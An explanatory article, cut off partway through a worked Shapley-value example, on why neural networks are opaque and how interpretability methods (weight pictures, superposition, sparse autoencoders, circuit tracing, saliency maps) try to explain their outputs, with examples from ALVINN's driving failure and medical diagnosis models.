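# The opacity of neural networks and the demand for explanations in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving

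## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray or of a car's camera image, into outputs, such as a probability of disease or a steering direction. Its designers choose its structure, but they do not write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Instead, a training procedure uses examples to set the network's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute an output. A network is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced an output, even with full access to the network. Opacity matters most when someone has to account for the result, such as a doctor who acts on a flagged scan or an investigator who must find out why a car failed to brake.

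An early case dates from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a computer to steer a Humvee by having it copy a human driver for a few minutes at a time. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, reports that all seemed to go well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel in time. He had built the system and could print out every number in it, but nothing marked which of those numbers, if any, had to do with bridges.

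### Neurons, weights and training

*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) presents ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a system whose network is small enough to describe completely. A camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, supplies 960 inputs. These feed four neurons in a middle or "hidden" layer, which feed 30 output neurons that stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

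A neuron multiplies each input by a number, that input's weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the total that keeps the result within bounds. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A layer is a row of neurons that work side by side, and a "deep" network has more than one hidden layer.

Take a toy neuron, with invented numbers, whose output runs from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). It has two inputs, each running from −1 for the darkest pixels to +1 for the brightest: a pixel in the upper left corner of the image, with a weight of −1.5, and a pixel on the lane line, with a weight of 0.4. The bias is 0.1. The vehicle has drifted to the left, so the grass of the median fills the corner and shows up dark, at −0.9. The lane-line pixel stands at 0.5. The sum is

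(−1.5 × −0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 1.35 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.65

and the curve, here the hyperbolic tangent, turns 1.65 into 0.93. The vehicle steers right, as it should. Now put it in the same position on a bridge, where a pale barrier hides the grass and the corner pixel jumps to +0.9:

(−1.5 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = −1.35 + 0.20 + 0.10 = −1.05

The output is −0.78, and the vehicle turns hard left, towards the barrier.

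Training sets the weights by repeated correction. It compares the network's output with the right answer, which for ALVINN was the human driver's steering direction, and works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, does this by starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers. If the toy neuron were trained on the bridge image with 0.93 as the right answer, one correction (on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1) would move the corner weight from −1.5 to about −1.44 and the lane-line weight from 0.4 to about 0.43. The neuron would then depend slightly less on the corner and slightly more on the line. ALVINN needed about 100 rounds of correction on a changing store of 200 images, which took roughly four minutes of driving.

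### Why the Humvee swerved

The network that failed had trained on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway, with grass along the left side the whole way. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the patch of grass in the corner of the image, so the size of the patch predicted the correct steering direction very well. Pomerleau showed that the network depended on the grass by drawing its weights. For each hidden neuron he made a picture of 960 squares, white where a bright pixel would raise the neuron's activity and black where it would lower it. Large weights were in the upper corners, while the centre and bottom of the image had little influence. When a guardrail replaced the grass in the images, the average steering error more than doubled. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass.

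Researchers now call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. More driving would not necessarily have removed it because, as Pomerleau pointed out, bridges are rare, so a network can keep its total error low by using the grass everywhere and doing badly on the few images without it. Adding random speckle to the training images made the problem worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. Adding or altering whole objects in three quarters of the training images, mostly towards the upper corners, worked because it made the edges of the scene an unreliable guide. The earlier network had driven about four miles before failing. The retrained one crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles on the same highway before a change in the width of the road made it fail.

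The two accounts of the episode differ somewhat. Scientific American places the Humvee on city streets and credits the discovery to extensive tests of how the network responded to different images, whereas the thesis places the failure on a highway and emphasizes the pictures of the weights. Pomerleau used both methods because the pictures explained only part of the network. He wrote in the thesis that "artificial neural networks are not just black boxes", and for ALVINN that was largely true, since many hidden neurons had weights in the shape of a road or a road edge. But he could not interpret the weights of others, and the pictures did not show how the four neurons worked together.

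In one test, Pomerleau trained a network only on straight roads and right turns. Its weights showed little sign of a problem. He then fed in images of roads at many positions and angles and recorded how strongly each one activated the correct output. The results clearly showed that the network suppressed the correct steering direction on left turns. So even in a network with four hidden neurons, a person could examine every weight and miss a failure that would send the vehicle off the road.

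### What remains after full disclosure

ALVINN has 3,994 weights, including biases, according to Waibel's lecture *ALVINN*. ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier that medical researchers have often adapted to scans, has about 25 million parameters. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, handles text, images and video. The company's description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time, in 93 layers. Reading out one parameter a second would take a little over an hour for ALVINN and about 89,000 years for Kimi K3. These numbers are not secret. Moonshot put Kimi K3's parameters online, and in November 2026 it released those of a newer version, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

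Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*. The first is secrecy, when a company or government withholds how a system works to protect a product or stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or follow the mathematics even when they have access to both. The third is the scale and form of the computation itself. A trained network computes its output through a great many small multiplications, which need not correspond to the steps a person would take to reason about the same task.

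Each source calls for a different remedy. A court order or an audit can end secrecy, and a hospital or crash investigator who lacks the skill can hire an expert. Neither remedy helps with scale and form, because even an expert with full access faces the same trillions of numbers. Scale and form is the only one of Burrell's sources that remains after complete disclosure, so only it fits the strict sense of "opaque" given at the start. In practice the sources often occur together. A carmaker may refuse to release a network that its own engineers could not explain either.

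Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses a somewhat different classification, based on who finds a system opaque. A bank customer may not know why a system turned down an application even though the bank could find out, which Müller calls shallow opacity. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, they could not find out whatever effort they made. Müller complains that Burrell's general definition, which concerns the person receiving a decision, describes only shallow opacity. That seems a fair criticism of the definition but less fair to the paper, since Burrell's category of scale and form covers experts too. ALVINN is a useful test case for both accounts, because it was opaque to its own designer on the day of the swerve but much less so after some weeks or months of analysis. How far analysis can reduce opacity in networks millions of times larger is an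 empirical question, and part of the difficulty is that such networks store more features in a layer than it has neurons (superposition).

### Kinds of explanation

To avoid this problem, a designer can build an interpretable model, one whose path from input to output a person can follow. Examples include a checklist that adds points for age, blood pressure and family history, and a short tree of yes-or-no questions. Alternatively, the designer can keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for an output. A common kind in medical imaging is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of a scan that supposedly influenced the output most.

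Designers of driving systems face a similar choice. A modular driving system has separate parts for perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those things will go), planning (which path to take) and control (how to steer and brake along it). An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network to map sensor data to a path or to control commands. ALVINN, an early end-to-end design, mapped a camera image to a steering direction. The parts of a modular system may well be opaque neural networks too, but they pass each other data that an engineer can read, such as a list of detected vehicles with positions and speeds. After a crash, an investigator can check whether the pedestrian was on that list. ALVINN had no such list, only the activity of four hidden neurons between the camera image and the steering direction. Many real designs fall in between, such as a single trained network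 that also outputs the objects it has detected.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the diagnosis from one scan or a single swerve, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all its inputs. Pomerleau wanted a global explanation from the pictures of the weights. For the toy neuron on the bridge, a complete local explanation is the sum written out, with −1.35 from the corner, +0.20 from the lane line and +0.10 from the bias.

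Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. Blaming the toy neuron's swerve on a faded lane line would be plausible but unfaithful, because the lane line was pushing the vehicle to the right. Anyone can check this for a single neuron by looking at the sum, but checking an explanation for a network with 25 million parameters takes experiments, such as altering the part of the image that the explanation names and seeing whether the output changes.

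A faithful explanation may still not help the person who receives it. A trial with radiologists is needed to find out whether it improves their decisions. It satisfies a regulator only if it provides what the rule requires.

People who ask "why?" may also want a justification, not a cause. Müller argues that the worry about opacity comes from the human practice of justifying decisions, and that the customer whom the bank turned down wants reasons that would make the refusal right rather than a list of causes. The swerve at the bridge can be causally explained by the corner weights, but it has no justification, because the presence of a barrier is no reason to steer into it.

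Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, described a hypothetical case to the journal *Nature*. A neural network trained on old mammograms from women whose later history is known flags the tissue of an apparently healthy woman. The network may have picked up a real marker of cancer that no doctor knows about. If its past predictions have been very accurate, she has reason to take the flag seriously, even though nobody can say what caused it. But she would have to decide about a preventive mastectomy without knowing what her risk factor is.

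Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, was less troubled. He told *Nature* that people trust their own brains all the time without any idea of how they work. This is a reasonable objection to demanding complete transparency. Müller accepts it and asks only for justification "to an extent", which rises with the stakes and is very high in law and in safety-critical work. On this view, the doctor has to be able to explain the decision, and the network matters because the decision was based on it.

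### Measuring accuracy

Vedaldi's argument depends on the network's track record, which a single percentage of correct answers summarizes poorly. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that says nobody has it is right 99% of the time. Medical studies therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately. In the invented example below, a network gives each of nine patients a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital flags every score of 0.50 or more.

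| Patient | Score | Has the disease | Flagged at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.70 | no | yes |
| D | 0.64 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.40 | no | no |
| F | 0.35 | yes | no |
| G | 0.30 | no | no |
| H | 0.22 | no | no |
| I | 0.08 | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not flag, here four of five, or 80%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity, and raising it tends to do the opposite. At a threshold of 0.33, the system would also flag patient F, who has the disease, and patient E, who does not, so sensitivity would rise to 100% and specificity would fall to 60%.

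The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients whom the system wrongly flags. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the sick patient scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

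All of these figures are calculated from scores and outcomes alone. Suppose the sicker patients in a study had their X-rays taken on a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner. A network that based its scores on the mark and ignored the lungs could reach an AUC of 0.85. It would keep that AUC in every test where the mark and the disease still occurred together, just as ALVINN drove well as long as there was grass.

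## Why does access to every parameter not explain a decision?

Scale is the most obvious obstacle to explaining a network's decision, but a network small enough to print on a few sheets of paper already has most of the other obstacles, and scale makes them worse. Pomerleau could look at every weight leading into ALVINN's hidden neurons and still miss a failure.

### A weight means little on its own

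The toy neuron from the bridge could sit in a hidden layer and feed its output to a second neuron that steers the vehicle. Its corner weight of −1.5 shows that a dark corner raises its activity, but whether this turns the vehicle right or left depends on its outgoing weight. Reversing the signs of the hidden neuron's two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight changes the corner weight to +1.5 but leaves the steering unchanged. On the highway image, the hidden neuron's activity changes from 0.93 to −0.93, but the reversed outgoing weight cancels this change, so the steering neuron receives the same input as before. The same is true for every other image.

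An engineer can also reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's output, as long as each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1). Four neurons have 24 orders, which combined with the sign reversals give 384 different sets of weights that produce identical driving. For 100 neurons, the number of orders alone has 158 digits. Some parts of a network have infinitely many equivalents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can scramble the numbers a language model uses to represent words, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and get an identical model.

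A network can still be explained, since an explanation of one version carries over to all the others. But the explanation has to describe patterns across many weights, because nobody can look up what a single weight does the way a mechanic looks up a part.

### Superposition

A harder obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Features are roughly properties of the input, such as a curved edge, a dog's snout or, in a network for chest X-rays, a pacemaker, and researchers use them to describe what a network represents. The definition is unsettled; Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as whatever a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admit that this is slightly circular. If every feature had its own neuron, a radiologist could read a hidden layer like a list of findings. In large language models, neurons that each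 represent a single feature seem to be rare. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features: a pacemaker, a rib fracture and fluid around the lung. Each feature gets a direction, meaning a pair of activities for the two neurons, and the three directions lie 120 degrees apart:

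pacemaker (1, 0); fracture (−0.5, 0.87); fluid (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of two directions, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, measures their overlap. A direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two. For fracture and fluid, the dot product is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, where 0.87 is the rounded value of √3/2.

The next layer recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the neurons' activities with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. With only a pacemaker on the film, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. With a pacemaker and a fracture, the activities add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.

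| On the X-ray | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Pacemaker read as | Fracture read as | Fluid read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fracture | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluid | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pacemaker and fracture | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two findings occur together, the layer recovers each at half strength, and when all three occur together, the result looks the same as a clean film. Individual neurons are hard to interpret even when the layer works perfectly. Neuron 1 changes with all three features and neuron 2 with two of them, so an activity of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean a fracture or fluid. Researchers call neurons that respond to several features polysemantic. Choosing different axes would not help, because two axes cannot line up with three directions.

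Training can settle on an arrangement like this because the errors are rare. If each of the three findings appears on 1% of films, independently of the others, only about 1% of the films with any finding show more than one. If each appeared on half of all films, the share would be 57%. The arrangement also depends on ReLU. Elhage and colleagues split a network's error into the error from leaving features out and the error from interference between them. Without ReLU, the interference error is the sum of the squared dot products between different features. With three equally important features, leaving one out adds an error of 1. Storing all three at 120 degrees leaves nothing out, but each of the six ordered pairs adds 0.25, for a total of 1.5, so dropping a feature gives a lower error. With ReLU, negative overlaps add no error as long as only one feature is present, and the total falls to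 zero.

Elhage and colleagues also showed this happening in training. They gave small networks five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same kind of network with equally important features, describes an intermediate state in which directions already overlap but some features are still not stored. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

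These are toy networks with invented features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. But the idea fits the many polysemantic neurons researchers have found in real networks, and most of the reverse engineering described below relies on it.

### Some questions are hard to compute

An expert could ask which of a patient's findings were enough by themselves to produce the output, instead of trying to read the neurons. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much computation such questions take. They call a set of input values a sufficient reason if fixing those values guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and they look for the smallest such set.

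For a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, the search is easy. Take an invented one that flags pneumonia when

3 × (low oxygen) + 1 × (fever) + 1 × (cough) + 1 × (chest pain)

reaches 3, where each finding counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. A patient has low oxygen, a fever and a cough. Low oxygen alone is a sufficient reason, because it contributes 3 and nothing else can lower the total. The general method ranks the inputs by how strongly they push towards the output, keeps the top few, sets the rest to their least helpful values and checks whether the output survives. The time this takes grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time).

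In a network with hidden layers, inputs cannot be ranked one by one, because a finding may matter only in combination with others. The obvious way to find the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output whatever the others are, is to try every set and, for each one, every way of filling in the rest. Thirty yes-or-no inputs already have about a billion subsets. Barceló and colleagues showed that no method is likely to do much better in general. For multilayer networks, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, so on standard assumptions it would stay hard even for a machine that could answer any question in the better-known class NP in one step. Even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete, and theorists do not expect a fast general method for that either. Finding the fewest inputs that must change to reverse the output is NP-complete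 for multilayer networks but easy for perceptrons.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for trees of yes-or-no questions, which people usually consider readable. Counting how many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to a positive output is easy for trees but hard for perceptrons. So whether trees or perceptrons are more interpretable depends on what you ask about them.

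These are all worst-case results. Assuming P and NP differ, as nearly all theorists do, they rule out a method that is fast for every network of a given type. But the network in a particular scanner may be far from the worst case, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the first point and suggest looking for properties that predict how hard a model is to explain in practice. They do not claim to have measured human understanding. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision, but if the perceptron has 10,000 inputs, that reason might contain 4,000 values, which is too many for a doctor to use.

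### Why did training produce this network?

An investigator may also want to know how a network came to have its weights. For ALVINN, the answer was simply that grass lined the road for two miles. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that answers are usually much harder to find. They distinguish prediction opacity, which concerns the finished network, from learning opacity, which is the lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and what results. The people who run the training have the code, the data and every intermediate weight, so learning opacity is not caused by a lack of access.

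Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature and identify three sources of difficulty. The first is that training begins from random weights, and the range from which an engineer draws them can determine whether the network learns at all. They cite a 2015 experiment in which a network failed to learn under one scheme for setting the initial weights but learned under another that differed in one setting, and a 2010 study in which such choices changed the error on new images by up to 12%.

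The size and direction of each correction to a weight depend on the current values of potentially all the other weights, so every correction alters the conditions for the next one. Because of this feedback, no simple chain of causes leads from a training image to a final weight.

Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang that Stein and Raidl cite, a change to one training image reversed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The change was too small for a person to see, so no one could have anticipated the reversals by looking through the training set.

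This is good evidence that detailed histories of training are out of reach for now. Stein and Raidl go further. They argue that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so some opacity may be irreducible, and attempts to reduce it other than by building interpretable models from the start "might be a pipe dream". That conclusion seems hasty, because an unpredictable training process can still produce a network that people can analyse. A history of training can also be useful without being detailed. Pomerleau could not have retraced ALVINN's corrections one by one, but he found that it had learned to follow the grass, and he used that finding to fix it.

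### Sparse autoencoders

Most attempts to undo superposition use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. If a layer holds many overlapping features with only a few present at a time, researchers should be able to recover them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe and test this method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

The researcher records a layer's activities, a list of numbers x, for a great many inputs. An encoder converts x into a much longer list z, often 16 to 64 times as long, and a decoder tries to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions:

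z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so it favours lists with few active entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the X-ray example, the autoencoder would receive two numbers and ideally return three, one for each finding. People or a language model then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

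Early work with this method on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers later applied it to models as large as GPT-4. It is hard to check whether the entries in z are the features that the network uses, because nobody has the true list. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated activities in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They trained four current designs of autoencoder on these activities. All four rebuilt the activities fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. Rare features are likely to matter in medicine, where an unusual finding can decide the diagnosis. The invented features pointed in random directions, which real ones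 may not, so these percentages are not estimates for a real model. They do show that an autoencoder can rebuild activities well and still get most of the features wrong.

In a second test, on two real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some part stayed at or near random values throughout training. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. So the usual scores hardly distinguish learned features from partly random ones.

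Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can also produce different features, and a specific feature can take over some of the cases a general one should cover, so that the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". According to *ADAG* (2026), a paper on labelling features automatically, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that the causal chains researchers trace through plain neurons are about as compact as those they trace through autoencoder features. If that holds up, part of the case for using autoencoders is weaker than it looked.

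### Circuit tracing

A list of features still does not explain an output, because it leaves out how the features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that is intended to trace these effects in language models. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary neurons process it at each position.

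The researchers first train a transcoder, which imitates what a layer of neurons does to its input, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds activities at one point. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, had up to 30 million features. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

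That is too poor a match for explaining individual outputs, so for each prompt they add error terms that cover the gap between the replacement and the original, and they freeze how much the attention layers draw on each word. The two outputs then match exactly on that prompt. The freezing also makes each feature's input a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, like the sum for the toy neuron on the bridge. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activity times a weight, and it becomes an arrow in an "attribution graph" that runs from the words of the prompt to the output.

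The full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers discard the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many features and explains about 20% less of the behaviour, but it often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. They then group related features by hand. Finally, they suppress or boost a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Without this test, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model.

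These methods account for only part of a model's behaviour. The transcoder missed 11.5% of the layers' activity in the research model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a representative graph for the research model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, while the rest began in error terms that nobody can interpret. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partial explanations, was 80%. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

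The graphs can leave out important parts of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marking the correct option was active after the letter B. The graph did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because that happened in the frozen attention layers. When the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly everything in the graph above the scrambled words was error terms. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has switched off a feature that would have prevented that answer.

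Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's activity through a different computation from the one the layer performs. When they made the same change in the replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. Larger transcoders reproduced the activity more accurately but did slightly worse on this test.

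Tracing circuits also takes considerable labour. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mostly automates the grouping of features and was tested on two simple circuits about state capitals. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to a model that handles images as well as text, which brings it closer to radiology, but human experts still derive the final circuit.

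### Medical models

In a well-known medical example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check, and the model suggested visual disturbances. That is a sensible choice if one suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure.

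Features for preeclampsia were active even though the prompt did not contain the word. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure, while the other symptoms contributed considerably less. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the condition, including visual problems. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis.

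*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats this as evidence against mere parroting, since the diagram of a parroting model should have arrows running straight from the words of the prompt to the answer. The suppression experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the original model, not just the replacement. It shows that the preeclampsia features helped cause this answer, but not that they were the whole cause. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagram as a partial account of a single textbook case and warn against taking it as a reason to trust medical answers without a human expert. In another of their cases, a man with signs of heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and they could not tell from the graph whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another.

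Research on scans is further behind. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the internal representations that two image models produced for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. They report that ten features recovered 87.8% of the performance of BiomedParse, a biomedical model, at recognizing anatomy. They measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The full representation scored 0.907, so the ten features scored about 0.80. Guessing would recover 55% by the same calculation. The ten features kept nearly three quarters of the full representation's advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for so few.

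A language model then described each of 100 features, and a second copy of the model had to pick the right description out of five. It did so for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. The study by Wesp and colleagues is limited because the scans show only normal anatomy and no radiologist has judged the descriptions. In a trial search for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient, the BiomedParse features brought up chest images. The study also supports the warning of Korznikov and colleagues, because autoencoders could rebuild the representations of an untrained network with random weights quite well, even though those representations contained almost nothing useful about anatomy.

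Researchers have also begun to examine errors. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to study why MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, changes some answers when someone rewords the question. The autoencoder was made for the general model underlying MedGemma. The evidence offered that it also fits MedGemma is a low reconstruction error, which doesn't show much about whether its features are right. According to *CRAFT* (2026), which traces failures in medical models of this kind, earlier circuit studies of such models had not examined clinical failures, the cases in which a hospital would most want an explanation.

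### Temporary or permanent?

Many of the people who build these tools attribute opacity to the tools' limitations. Ameisen and colleagues expect better replacement models to make more behaviour readable, whether through gradual improvements or a quite different way of decomposing networks. They name attention as one of the most important places to start. They have some grounds for this optimism, because their transcoders missed less of the activity when given more features, and the individual features became easier to interpret. Other researchers hope to avoid the problem by training networks with few connections, which are readable from the start.

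The opposing view is that opacity is inherent in how networks compute and learn. Stein and Raidl hold a version of this view, as would anyone who thinks that much of AI is deeply opaque in Müller's sense. The complexity results give it some support, but only for exact answers in the worst case. The size of the graphs may be a better argument. If the true account of one answer has thousands of interacting parts, even a perfect tool would return thousands of parts, which would hardly help a doctor. A shorter account would be readable, but it would leave out some of what the network did.

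How complete an explanation must be depends on the question. A crash investigator who wants to know whether the network responded to the pedestrian doesn't need a full account, and may get an answer by altering the image and running the network again. Someone who wants assurance that a diagnostic model has no other shortcut like ALVINN's reliance on grass needs a nearly complete inventory of the model's features. Current tools cannot produce one, and the tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that researchers could not yet tell a complete inventory from a bad one.

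## Do explanation methods show what the network did?

Most of the explanations that doctors and engineers see come from older post-hoc methods, and few come from circuit tracing. Post-hoc methods take a trained network and one input and return a heat map, a list of scores or a paragraph of text, often within seconds. Much of their appeal is that people can run them without understanding the network's features, but this also means that a convincing result may have little to do with what the network computed.

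### Maps from gradients

The simplest saliency map shows a gradient, for which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training, gives a value for every pixel. The map shows the values largest in magnitude as the brightest spots. For the toy neuron on the bridge, the gradient is −0.58 for the corner pixel and 0.16 for the lane line, so the map would correctly show the corner as brighter.

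On the highway, the corner pixel contributed just as much to the sum, but its gradient is only −0.21. The output there is already 0.93, close to its limit of 1, so small changes hardly move it. Researchers call this saturation, and several methods try to get around it. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, and moves to the real image in small steps, averaging the gradient along the way:

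IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The resulting scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. If the toy neuron's baseline is an image with both pixels at 0, the scores for the bridge image are −1.03 for the corner and +0.15 for the lane line. Their sum is −0.88, which is the change in output from 0.10 for the baseline to −0.78 for the bridge image.

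Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation instead discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, which gives crisp pictures.

Grad-CAM is a favourite in medical imaging. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, so that each filter k produces a grid of activities Aᵏ. Grad-CAM usually takes the grids from the last such layer, averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, and adds up the grids in those proportions:

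αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Z is the number of squares in a grid. Suppose two grids have weights of 0.6 and −0.2. In a square where their activities are 0.5 and 0.1, the map's value is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. In a square where they are 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is −0.12, which ReLU sets to zero, so the map leaves out evidence against the class. Software then enlarges the map to cover the scan. In ResNet-50, at its usual image size, the last grid has only 7 by 7 squares, too few to outline anything small.

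### Methods that query the network

Other methods need no access to the parameters. They change the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray*, a 2023 review, describes the most direct of these methods, occlusion. A grey square covers one part of the film after another, and the map marks the places where covering them lowers the score. This is slow when the image is large and the square is small.

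LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by hiding patches of an image, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients, one for each patch or measurement, are the explanation. A linear formula can match a curved function only near one point, so the explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original.

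Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a network estimates the risk of pneumonia from two findings, A and B. Its output is 0.1 with neither finding, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both. A patient has both, so the two findings have to share the difference between 0.8 and 0.1. The method adds the findings one at a time in every possible order:

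A first: A adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, then B adds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5
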